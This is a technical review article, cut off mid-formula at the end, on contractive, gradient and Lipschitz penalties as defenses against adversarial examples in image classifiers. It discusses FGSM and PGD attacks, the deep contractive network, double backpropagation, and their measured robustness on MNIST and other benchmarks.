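# Contractive, gradient and Lipschitz penalties as defenses against adversarial examples

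## Why was a smoother network expected to resist adversarial examples?

Contractive, gradient and Lipschitz penalties train a neural network so that a small change to its input cannot change its output much. Researchers proposed them as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added changes too faint to see to photographs that AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, had labeled correctly. AlexNet then labeled several unrelated pictures "ostrich". On every network they studied, they found such a change for every sample they tried.

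If a small change in a function's input causes a large change in its output, the function is too steep somewhere, and the natural remedy is to make it less steep. More than a decade later, the problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks remain far less robust than human vision.

### Scores, gradients and norms

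A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is the list of its pixel values, and computes one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In a neural network the scores leave the last layer as arbitrary real numbers, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it in the form

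loss = log(1 + Σ exp(score of class k − score of the correct class)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k. Only differences between scores appear in it, so training pushes the correct score away from the rest. The gap between the highest score and the next highest is the margin.

Researchers also use "margin" for the distance in input space from x to the decision boundary, the set of points where two scores tie. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) stress a practical difference between the two quantities. One pass through the network gives the gap between scores, but the exact distance is intractable to compute for a deep network. It is less confusing to keep "margin" for the gap and call the other quantity a distance.

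The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the training loss with respect to each input pixel. The Jacobian of a network, or of a single layer, is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, with one row per output and one column per input. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. It equals the largest singular value and never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

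Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an image. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the max norm is the largest change to any single value. A picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color images in ten classes, has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and a common limit on attacks lets each value change by up to 8/255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a max norm of about 0.03, an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L1 norm of about 96. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that an attack that searches for the smallest change in the max norm alters every pixel a little, while one that uses the L1 norm alters a few pixels a lot, sometimes only one.

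The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The global constant covers all inputs, while a local constant covers only those near one input. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a named attack can change each input by up to a stated amount. A stronger attack may be found later, so any measured value is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

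### The attacks

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change to an image that makes the network output a given wrong class while all pixel values stay within their range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the length of the change and the loss for the wrong class, using L-BFGS, a standard optimizer. They then searched for the smallest weight on length at which the attack still succeeded. The method works but is slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than four seconds per image on a small network for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

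*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single step. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, depending on the sign of the gradient at that pixel. This took 20 milliseconds on the same small network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the image back within the size limit whenever the total change exceeds it.

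Adversarial training is a defense that trains the network on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Szegedy and colleagues tried it with a constantly refreshed pool of examples, and FGSM later greatly reduced the computation it required. Mądry and colleagues gave it a general form as a min-max problem, in which training seeks the weights that minimize the average of the highest loss an attacker can cause on each example within a limit on perturbation size. Every smoothness penalty has had to compete with adversarial training.

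### Margin divided by gradient

The case for smoothness rests on a short calculation. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some rival. At x this difference is positive, and an attacker wants to bring it down to zero. Near x one can replace g by its tangent, so that a small change r turns g(x) into roughly g(x) + ∇g(x)·r, where ∇g(x) is the gradient of the score difference. The fastest way down is straight against that gradient, and each unit of L2 length then lowers g by the gradient's L2 norm. The boundary therefore lies at a distance of roughly

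g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖,

and the smallest such value over all rivals estimates the shortest successful attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from the fact that this formula is exact for a linear classifier. Their attack, DeepFool, applies it to a deep network repeatedly, taking a fresh tangent after each step. If the attacker's limit is on the max norm, the L1 norm of the gradient goes in the denominator, and for an L1 limit the max norm does.

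Training can move the decision boundary away from an input by raising the margin or by lowering the gradient of the score difference. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, argue that the cross-entropy loss already acts on the margin and that a penalty should lower the gradient. They show that the estimated distance to the boundary is at least the margin divided by √2 times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which makes that norm a sensible thing to penalize. However, multiplying all the scores by one tenth shrinks both the gradient and the margin tenfold and leaves the boundary where it was. A penalty therefore helps only if it lowers the gradient by a larger factor than it lowers the margin.

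The estimate is rough. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) compared it with boundary points computed by direct optimization, using a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes. The estimated distance was too short by a factor of about two for images very close to the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of twenty or more for images farther away. The estimated direction was more useful. Moving in that direction until the prediction flipped covered, on average, only 1.06 times the true shortest distance. These results come from one small network with smooth activation functions and 200 inputs, so the factors may not carry over to larger models.

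The formula can also overestimate how far an input must move before its classification changes, if g is flat at x but steep nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko replace the gradient at x with the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around x, which is the local Lipschitz constant of the score difference. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a distance within which no attack can succeed, as long as that distance does not exceed the radius of the ball. The estimate and the guarantee agree when the gradient hardly changes inside the ball, meaning that curvature is low and the network has high local linearity. A penalty applied only at the training inputs controls the estimate, but the guarantee also requires g to be flat around those inputs.

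### Rare pockets or too much linearity

Researchers disagreed from the start about why trained networks are so steep in certain directions. Szegedy and colleagues found it odd that a network could generalize well and still fail on images very close to its test images. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits, but that these pockets are dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test image. Their experiments with noise fit the claim that random sampling rarely hits these pockets. A network still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

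Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the analogy with a classifier that labels real numbers as positive or negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A randomly drawn number is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, even though it makes errors arbitrarily close to every number. They object that nobody had explained why training should produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had only pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks.

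Goodfellow and colleagues took the opposite view. Consider a purely linear score, the sum of the pixel values times a vector of weights w. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε does best to move every pixel by exactly ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

ε‖w‖₁,

that is, by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, or ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 4.8. A change of the same size with random signs would typically move it by less than 0.1, because the contributions mostly cancel. Many invisible changes add up when they all pull the same way, and no exotic pockets are necessary. Modern networks consist of nearly linear pieces because such pieces are easy to train, and so, the argument goes, they inherit the weakness.

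The evidence for this linearity hypothesis was the success of FGSM, which treats the loss as linear. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deep network of piecewise linear units, to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the scores along the attack direction. The plots had nearly straight segments, and the classification stayed wrong over a long stretch, which suggests that the adversarial examples were not confined to small pockets. The hypothesis could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues had enlarged adversarial changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 and tested them on a network trained on the other half of the data. Its error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share adversarial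 examples that sat in tiny accidental pockets, but they would share them if both had learned roughly the same linear weights.

Tanay and Griffin dispute the claim that high dimension is enough to produce adversarial examples. They argue that as the number of pixels grows, the score grows along with the attacker's effect on it, so their ratio stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as conspicuous as before. They also built a linear problem without any adversarial examples, in which half of each image is noise and the other half is plain black or plain white. Changing the prediction requires turning the plain half gray, which a person can see. These results weaken the claim about dimension, but the formula still holds, because the gradient of a linear score is w, and comparing ε‖w‖₁ with the margin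 is the same as the distance estimate.

Researchers have not settled whether adversarial examples arise from networks' high non-linearity or from their linearity. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) presents these as competing hypotheses. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict the assumption behind the linearity hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still reports no consensus on the mechanism.

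The two accounts suggest different defenses. If adversarial examples lie in pockets because training leaves the function unconstrained between the samples, a designer can search for the pockets and train on the examples found there, or change the training objective so that the function cannot vary so sharply near the data. If linearity is the cause, the designer needs less linear units. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function units, which respond only near one point in input space. A shallow network of these still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Deeper versions were hard to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models that are easy to optimize are also easy to perturb.

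The formula ε‖w‖₁ also suggests a simpler defense, which is to penalize the L1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on the first layer of a maxout network. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε they used successfully in adversarial training, left the network stuck above 5% error on its training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They argue that the penalty is too pessimistic because it is calculated as if an attacker could push every output in its worst direction at once, and because it continues to apply after the margin is large enough.

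Researchers who blamed adversarial examples on models being too linear wanted a function that is nearly constant around each training point and changes somewhere in between. Unlike a linear model, a network with a hidden layer can represent such a function. Researchers who blamed small pockets of misclassified inputs near the data could share this goal. Both groups therefore had a reason to penalize derivatives near the data, the first to reduce the slope and the second to remove sudden changes of slope.

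### Eight layer gains multiplied

Szegedy and colleagues showed how to bound the steepness of an existing network from its weights alone. Each layer acts on the output of the one before, so if one layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, together they can stretch it by at most 12. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore no larger than the product of its layers' constants.

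The Lipschitz constant of a single layer is fairly easy to bound. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero. Adding a constant does not change the difference between two points, and setting negative values to zero never moves them farther apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of the weight matrix. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, never increases the distance between points either. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position. Its matrix is enormous, but its spectral norm can be computed from the Fourier transforms of the filters using Parseval's formula.

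For AlexNet they obtained the following bounds. The running product is simple multiplication and leaves out the contrast-normalization layers.

| Layer | Bound on gain | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
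| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Each layer's bound is modest, but the bounds multiply, so together the eight layers permit an amplification of about 790,000. The product is large mainly because the network is deep, but depth also means that lowering every layer's bound shrinks it quickly. Halving every bound would divide the product by 256, to about 3,100. If every bound were 1, the output could never move farther than the input.

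Szegedy and colleagues noted that these numbers are upper bounds, so a large one does not imply that adversarial examples exist. The direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer doesn't stretch at all. A small bound does rule out adversarial examples, given a decent margin. If the whole network has Lipschitz constant L, a change of length r in the input can shift the difference between two scores by at most √2·L·r, so no change shorter than the margin divided by √2·L can alter the prediction. For AlexNet, with a margin of 10, that safe length would be about 0.000009, which is too small to be useful because a single brightness step in an 8-bit image is 0.004. Hein and Andriushchenko later found that global bounds of this sort were up to eight times looser than their local ones, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

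If a small bound excludes adversarial examples, one can add the bounds to the training loss so that training reduces them. Szegedy and colleagues proposed this in one sentence, without an experiment, and the benefit they mentioned was better generalization. Such a penalty depends only on the weights, and the bound it reduces holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike any real image. The local alternative is to penalize the Jacobian at the training examples, which reduces the network's sensitivity there but guarantees nothing elsewhere. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio used a layer-by-layer version of the local penalty in their 2014 deep contractive network, the first network trained this way as a defense.

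## What did the deep contractive network do, and how much did it gain?

The deep contractive network grew out of a method for learning features without labels. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, worked with autoencoders, which are networks that learn by reproducing their own input. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, turns the input x into a list of features, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds x from those features. Researchers at the time often trained an encoder this way and then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier. Rifai and colleagues reasoned that the features of a typical input should hardly move when the input changes slightly. They therefore minimized, over all training examples,

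reconstruction error + λ‖J(x)‖²,

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input, the norm is the Frobenius norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the contractive penalty.

On its own, this penalty would make the features constant. The reconstruction error prevents that, because the decoder cannot rebuild an image from features that never change. The encoder and decoder also share a weight matrix, so the encoder cannot shrink all the features while the decoder enlarges them. The encoder must stay sensitive in the directions in which training images differ from their neighbors, but it can become insensitive in all others. This would help as a defense if adversarial changes lie in directions in which real images do not vary.

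In 2011, the goal of contractive autoencoders was to lower error on clean inputs, and nobody was testing them on adversarial examples. A classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units misclassified 1.14% of MNIST test digits when initialized from a contractive autoencoder, compared with 1.78% from an ordinary autoencoder and 1.68% from one with weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

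### Cleaning the input first

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried to remove adversarial changes from the input without changing the classifier. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, a wide blur reduced the error on adversarial examples from 100% to 43.8% but raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

Gu and Rigazio did much better with an autoencoder, which they trained to turn adversarial examples back into the original digits and to leave clean digits unchanged. When they placed it in front of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the error on adversarial examples fell from 99.9% to 2.3%. The autoencoder also worked well on adversarial examples made for other networks.

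However, the autoencoder and the classifier form a deeper network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked these combined networks, they needed changes only about half as large as before. They suspected that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had learned nothing about the classification task. They concluded that the classifier had to learn to be insensitive to such changes, with all its layers trained together.

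### From the ideal penalty to one layer

Gu and Rigazio wrote down the penalty they would ideally have used:

loss + λ‖∂y/∂x‖,

where y is the network's output and ∂y/∂x is the Jacobian of the whole network. They judged this too expensive. A backward pass gives the derivatives of one output, so ten digit classes take ten passes, and training must then differentiate the result again with respect to the weights. Later researchers found cheaper ways to penalize the full Jacobian. Gu and Rigazio replaced it with a sum over layers,

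loss + Σ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖,

in which hⱼ is the output of layer j, h₀ is the input image, and the last h is y. Each term measures how strongly one layer reacts to the layer directly before it. They wrote the norms without a square but described the penalty they were adapting as a squared norm, and the square makes the calculation simple.

Consider a layer with weight matrix W. Unit i computes the sum zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ and outputs s(zᵢ), where s is the activation function. By the chain rule, the derivative of this output with respect to input j is s′(zᵢ)Wᵢⱼ. Squaring and adding up over all inputs and units gives

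‖J(x)‖² = Σᵢ s′(zᵢ)² · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

Each unit adds to the penalty the squared slope of its activation function times the squared length of its row of weights. This formula uses only quantities that the forward pass already produces, so Rifai and colleagues could calculate the penalty with about as much computation as the reconstruction error.

The contractive autoencoder used sigmoid units, whose output h lies between 0 and 1 and whose slope is h(1 − h). The slope is 0.25 at h = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at h = 0.95. Because the penalty squares the slope, a unit's contribution falls by a factor of about 28. A sigmoid network can therefore reduce the penalty without reducing its weights, by pushing its units' outputs toward 0 or 1, where the function is almost flat. On MNIST, 86% of the units in the contractive autoencoder had outputs below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% in the ordinary one.

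The contractive autoencoder's encoder was also flattest at the data and steeper farther out. Rifai and colleagues picked random points at increasing distances from a digit and divided the distance between each point's features and the digit's features by the distance between the two inputs. This ratio, which measures how steep the encoder is, at first rose with distance from the digit.

Two of the networks that Gu and Rigazio tested used rectified linear units (ReLU), which set negative sums to zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. The slope of such a unit is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so the penalty for one input becomes

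‖J(x)‖² = Σ (over active units i) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

For the hidden layers of a ReLU network, the contractive penalty is a modest variation on weight decay, a very old method, that applies only to active units. A unit with weights 3 and 4 that is active for 40% of the training images adds an average of 0.4 × (3² + 4²) = 10 to the penalty. Gradient descent cannot lower the penalty by switching units off, because a small change in a unit's weights does not change the slope of its ReLU. The penalty only shrinks the weights, and it shrinks them most in the units that are active most often.

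### How the layers combine

The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers. The Frobenius norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, so

‖∂y/∂x‖ ≤ ‖∂h₁/∂x‖ · ‖∂h₂/∂h₁‖ · … · ‖∂y/∂h_H‖,

where H is the number of hidden layers. The training objective contains a sum and the bound contains a product, but lowering the sum still lowers the bound. If the squared norms of three layers add up to S, their product is at most (S/3)³.

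The bound is loose, more so than the product of spectral norms that Szegedy and colleagues had computed for AlexNet. Suppose three layers of 100 units each pass their input on unchanged. Each layer's Jacobian is an identity matrix with Frobenius norm 10, so the bound is 1,000. The true Jacobian of the three layers together is also the identity, with norm 10. The bound is too large because each layer's Frobenius norm includes all 100 directions, so multiplying the norms counts the same directions repeatedly.

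The layer-wise penalty also counts sensitivity that a later layer removes before it reaches the output. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the sum over layers but leaves every output, and therefore the full Jacobian, the same.

Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their sum limits the network's capacity and does not guarantee an optimum of the ideal objective. They left measuring the resulting loss of accuracy to later work.

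### The results on MNIST

To test the penalty, Gu and Rigazio used a simplified form of the L-BFGS attack from Szegedy and colleagues. It applies the same trade-off between the length of the change and the loss to every image. They chose the trade-off that gave the smallest changes for which at least 99% of predictions were wrong. Because this makes the attack succeed almost always, a defense can show its benefit only by forcing larger changes. Gu and Rigazio trained four networks with and without the penalty and reported the average size of the change, which they called distortion.

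| Network | Clean error without penalty | Clean error with penalty | Distortion without penalty | Distortion with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| 400 autoencoder features and a classifier | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

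The distortion in the adversarial examples rose by 27%, 17%, 8% and 12% for the four networks, but the attack still fooled every penalized network on every example. Error on clean digits stayed the same for the autoencoder network and rose by a quarter to a third for the other three, or 30 to 50 more mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. Gu and Rigazio described this as no significant loss in accuracy.

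Gu and Rigazio's formula for distortion lacks a square root, almost certainly by mistake. It defines distortion as the average squared change per pixel, (1/n)Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², while Szegedy and colleagues take the square root of the same expression. If the table contained mean squares, a distortion of 0.084 would mean a typical change of 0.29 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.058 to 0.086 that Szegedy and colleagues reported, with the square root, for similar networks.

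An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying a distortion by 28, the square root of 784, gives the L2 distance. For the network that gained most, the distance rose from 2.35 to 3.00. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and changing nine gives a distance of 3. The penalty thus increased the size of an average attack from the equivalent of between five and six flipped pixels to nine. Even this gain is weak evidence, because a better attack might have found smaller changes.

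Part of the gain may have come from smaller weights. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that increasing the weight decay coefficient in a linear classifier from 0.0001 to 0.01 raised the average distortion from 0.062 to 0.1 and the test error from 7.4% to 9.4%. With a coefficient of 1, distortion reached 0.14 and test error 20%. Gu and Rigazio used weight decay in their unpenalized networks but did not report the effect of making it stronger. That comparison would be the most useful one to see, because their penalty acts on ReLU layers as a kind of weight decay.

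The paper compared the penalty with random noise on the network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images gave a distortion of 0.095 at 1.8% clean error. Adding noise to the hidden layers as well gave 0.099 at 2.0%. The contractive penalty gave 0.102, also at 2.0%, and combining it with input noise gave 0.108 at 2.2%. Noise in all layers therefore achieved four fifths of the penalty's gain at the same clean error. The paper doesn't estimate how much these figures would vary between training runs.

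It is no coincidence that noise came so close. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, worked out what small Gaussian noise does to an autoencoder's loss. If one expands the loss around the clean input, the first-order term averages to zero, and half the noise variance σ² times the sum of the second derivatives remains. For a squared-error loss this comes to

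σ²‖J(x)‖² + a term that shrinks as the error shrinks,

where J is now the Jacobian of the output. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the full Jacobian with a coefficient of 0.01. Gu and Rigazio knew of this link and chose the explicit penalty because training with noise needs many more passes over the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues, writing in the same year, considered noise a weak defense because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. They trained maxout networks with two kinds of noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, then attacked them with FGSM changes of 0.25 per pixel. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training lowered the error to 17.9%. The attack was also far larger than any in the contractive experiments. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, more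 than twice the average distance at which the best deep contractive network failed.

Goodfellow and colleagues credited Gu and Rigazio with one of the first steps toward resistant models, but said that no model had yet resisted attack while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. The clean errors in the table support this. Five years later, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, listed the network as an early defense based on gradient regularization. They named an attack that breaks the defense for many of the others on their list but not for this one, although the attack in the original experiments had already succeeded on every image.

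### Layer-wise penalties in 2025 and 2026

The layer-wise penalty has recently returned, mostly for other purposes. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, proposes adding to the loss

λ · (1/L) Σ (over layers) Σᵢ s′(zᵢ)²‖Wᵢ‖²,

where L is the number of layers and Wᵢ is the weight row of unit i. This is the contractive penalty for one layer, averaged over the layers with equal coefficients. Martnishn presents per-layer penalties that take the activation slope into account as underexplored, and does not cite Gu and Rigazio.

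The study covers 960 training runs, one for each combination of four activation functions, six regularization methods, eight datasets and five random seeds. All the networks are small, with two or three hidden layers. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty and 76.27% with no regularization. The penalty also beat dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, and spectral normalization, which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, but not by a statistically significant margin.

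Martnishn deliberately corrupted some of the datasets, giving 40% of the MNIST training digits wrong labels and adding Gaussian noise ten times as powerful as the signal to a set of heart recordings. Martnishn ran no adversarial attack and warns against extending the results to adversarial changes without further tests. Wrong labels test whether a network memorizes its training set, so results from them are weak evidence of how it responds to small changes in the input.

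A slightly earlier version, *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026), penalizes the Jacobian accumulated from the input up to each layer, which is closer to the ideal objective of 2014. The largest input gradients of an ordinary ReLU network were nearly three times as large as the penalized network's. This alone does not show that the penalized network is harder to fool, because its margins may also have shrunk.

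Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) did test against attacks in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) replaces a stack of layers with a state that evolves continuously over time according to a learned rule. The system is contractive if any two starting states move toward each other exponentially fast. A computer advances the state in small steps, adding a small update to the current state each time. If the update ignored the state, its Jacobian would be zero, but the distance between two states would stay the same. Contraction therefore requires an update that moves states closer together, which a small Jacobian alone does not ensure.

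Zakwan and colleagues first derive a penalty on the Jacobian of the rule, then one on the weights alone that takes less computation. This second penalty pushes each unit's weight on itself to be negative and large enough to outweigh its connections to other units. It covers the neural ODE but not the convolution before it or the classifying layer after it. With their settings, a rate of 2 and a time span of 0.1, their definition of contraction requires distances to shrink by only 18%. Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed when they varied the rate from 0.1 to 15.

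They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, limiting the change in each pixel to between 0.01 and 0.03. At the 0.03 limit, the penalty raised robust accuracy under PGD from 36% to 66% on MNIST, and from 11% to 26% on FashionMNIST, a similar benchmark of clothing pictures. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% and 88%. These gains are larger than the deep contractive network's, but the attacks were weak. Changing every pixel by 0.03 gives an L2 length of 0.84, about a third of the average that Gu and Rigazio needed to fool an undefended network. The 0.03 limit is also less than an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST in 2014.

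Zakwan and colleagues also checked whether the penalty had merely hidden useful gradients from the attacker. They made adversarial examples on an unpenalized neural ODE and tried them on the penalized one, which classified 89.3% correctly at a perturbation size of 0.03. When PGD attacked the penalized model directly, its accuracy was 64.9%. If its gradients had been useless, the direct attack should have done worse than the transferred one. This result rules out the crudest kind of gradient masking, but PGD may have missed adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find.

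## How does a penalty on the input gradient work?

Gu and Rigazio wanted to penalize the Jacobian of the whole network, but computing it takes one backward pass for each class. The training loss is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every pixel. Penalizing this input gradient constrains all the layers together and takes much less computation than penalizing the full Jacobian.

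Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the method in 1991, before adversarial examples were discovered in neural networks. They called it double backpropagation and used it to reduce errors on new data. They found that it led to smaller weights, which kept the units in the nearly linear part of their activation functions more of the time. The contractive autoencoder later had the opposite effect, pushing its sigmoid units toward 0 or 1. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, describe how researchers, themselves included, rediscovered the idea several times. Modern software lets researchers add the penalty in one line of code, but Drucker and LeCun had to derive the necessary gradients by hand, and slow computers limited them to networks with two hidden layers.

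### One training step

Double backpropagation minimizes, on average over the training examples,

loss + λ‖∇ₓ loss‖²,

where ∇ₓ loss is the input gradient, the norm is the L2 norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun used squared error as the loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced it with cross-entropy when they tested the method as a defense.

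Each training step begins with an ordinary forward pass, which computes the scores and the loss. The first backward pass then computes derivatives of the loss, layer by layer. In ordinary training this pass stops at the weights of the first layer, but here it continues to the pixels. The penalty is the sum of the squared pixel derivatives. Since every weight affects the penalty through both the forward and backward passes, a second backward pass runs back through both to find how the penalty changes with each weight. The update then lowers the loss and the penalty together.

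The second backward pass involves second derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivative of ‖∇ₓ loss‖² with respect to a single weight w is

2 Σᵢ (∂loss/∂xᵢ) · (∂²loss/∂w∂xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the pixels. The last factor is the rate at which the derivative at pixel i changes with w, and there is one such factor for every pair of a weight and a pixel. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 784 units on MNIST. It has about 1.85 million weights and 784 input pixels, which makes 1.45 billion pairs. Ororbia and colleagues point out that training needs only the sum for each weight, so the program never has to compute the pairs separately.

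Ross and Doshi-Velez found that training with the gradient penalty took slightly more than twice the normal time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM took closer to three times the normal time. The penalized networks also seemed to need more steps to converge. Some software did not support second derivatives for every operation.

### Flatter or more confident

A linear classifier with two classes shows what the penalty does to the weights. Let g = w·x be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, and let p be the probability of the correct class. The loss is log(1 + e^(−g)) and the input gradient is −(1 − p)w, so the penalty is λ(1 − p)²‖w‖². Gradient descent on this penalty moves the weights in the direction

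−w + p‖w‖²x.

The first part of the update shrinks the weights, as weight decay does. The second part adds a multiple of the input to the weights, which raises the score of the correct class. The penalty can therefore fall because the classifier becomes flatter or because it becomes more confident in the correct answer.

The factor (1 − p)² also determines how much each example contributes to the penalty. At p = 0.5 the penalty is a quarter of λ‖w‖², but at p = 0.99 it is a ten-thousandth. Varga and colleagues prove more generally that, for a deep network trained with cross-entropy, the input gradient is the transposed Jacobian of the scores multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The penalty therefore does little to shrink the Jacobian at examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

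A network can lower its input gradient without becoming more robust by scaling up its scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten, for example, leaves the decision boundary where it was but makes the network so confident that the input gradient nearly vanishes at most correctly classified examples. An attacker who follows this gradient then gets little useful information, which is a form of gradient masking. At misclassified examples, the gradient can become ten times larger or more, so the penalty discourages this scaling as long as the network makes some errors on its training set.

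Ross and Doshi-Velez found no sign of the shortcut in their penalized networks, which gave higher probabilities to the wrong classes than the other networks did and had moderate gradients. The shortcut did appear in networks they trained with defensive distillation, an earlier defense that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The loss gradients of the distilled networks were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left many images unchanged. The distilled networks looked robust until Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked them with examples made on other networks.

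### The worst loss within a ball

Drucker and LeCun's penalty is closely related to adversarial training. For small changes, the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, so Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation for a linear score applies, with the input gradient in place of the weights. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε does best with FGSM, which raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

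An attacker with a limit on the L2 norm does best to move straight along the gradient, which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's L2 norm. With a limit on the L1 norm, the best choice is to spend the whole change on the pixel with the largest derivative. All three cases fit the formula

worst loss within ε ≈ clean loss + ε‖∇ₓ loss‖*,

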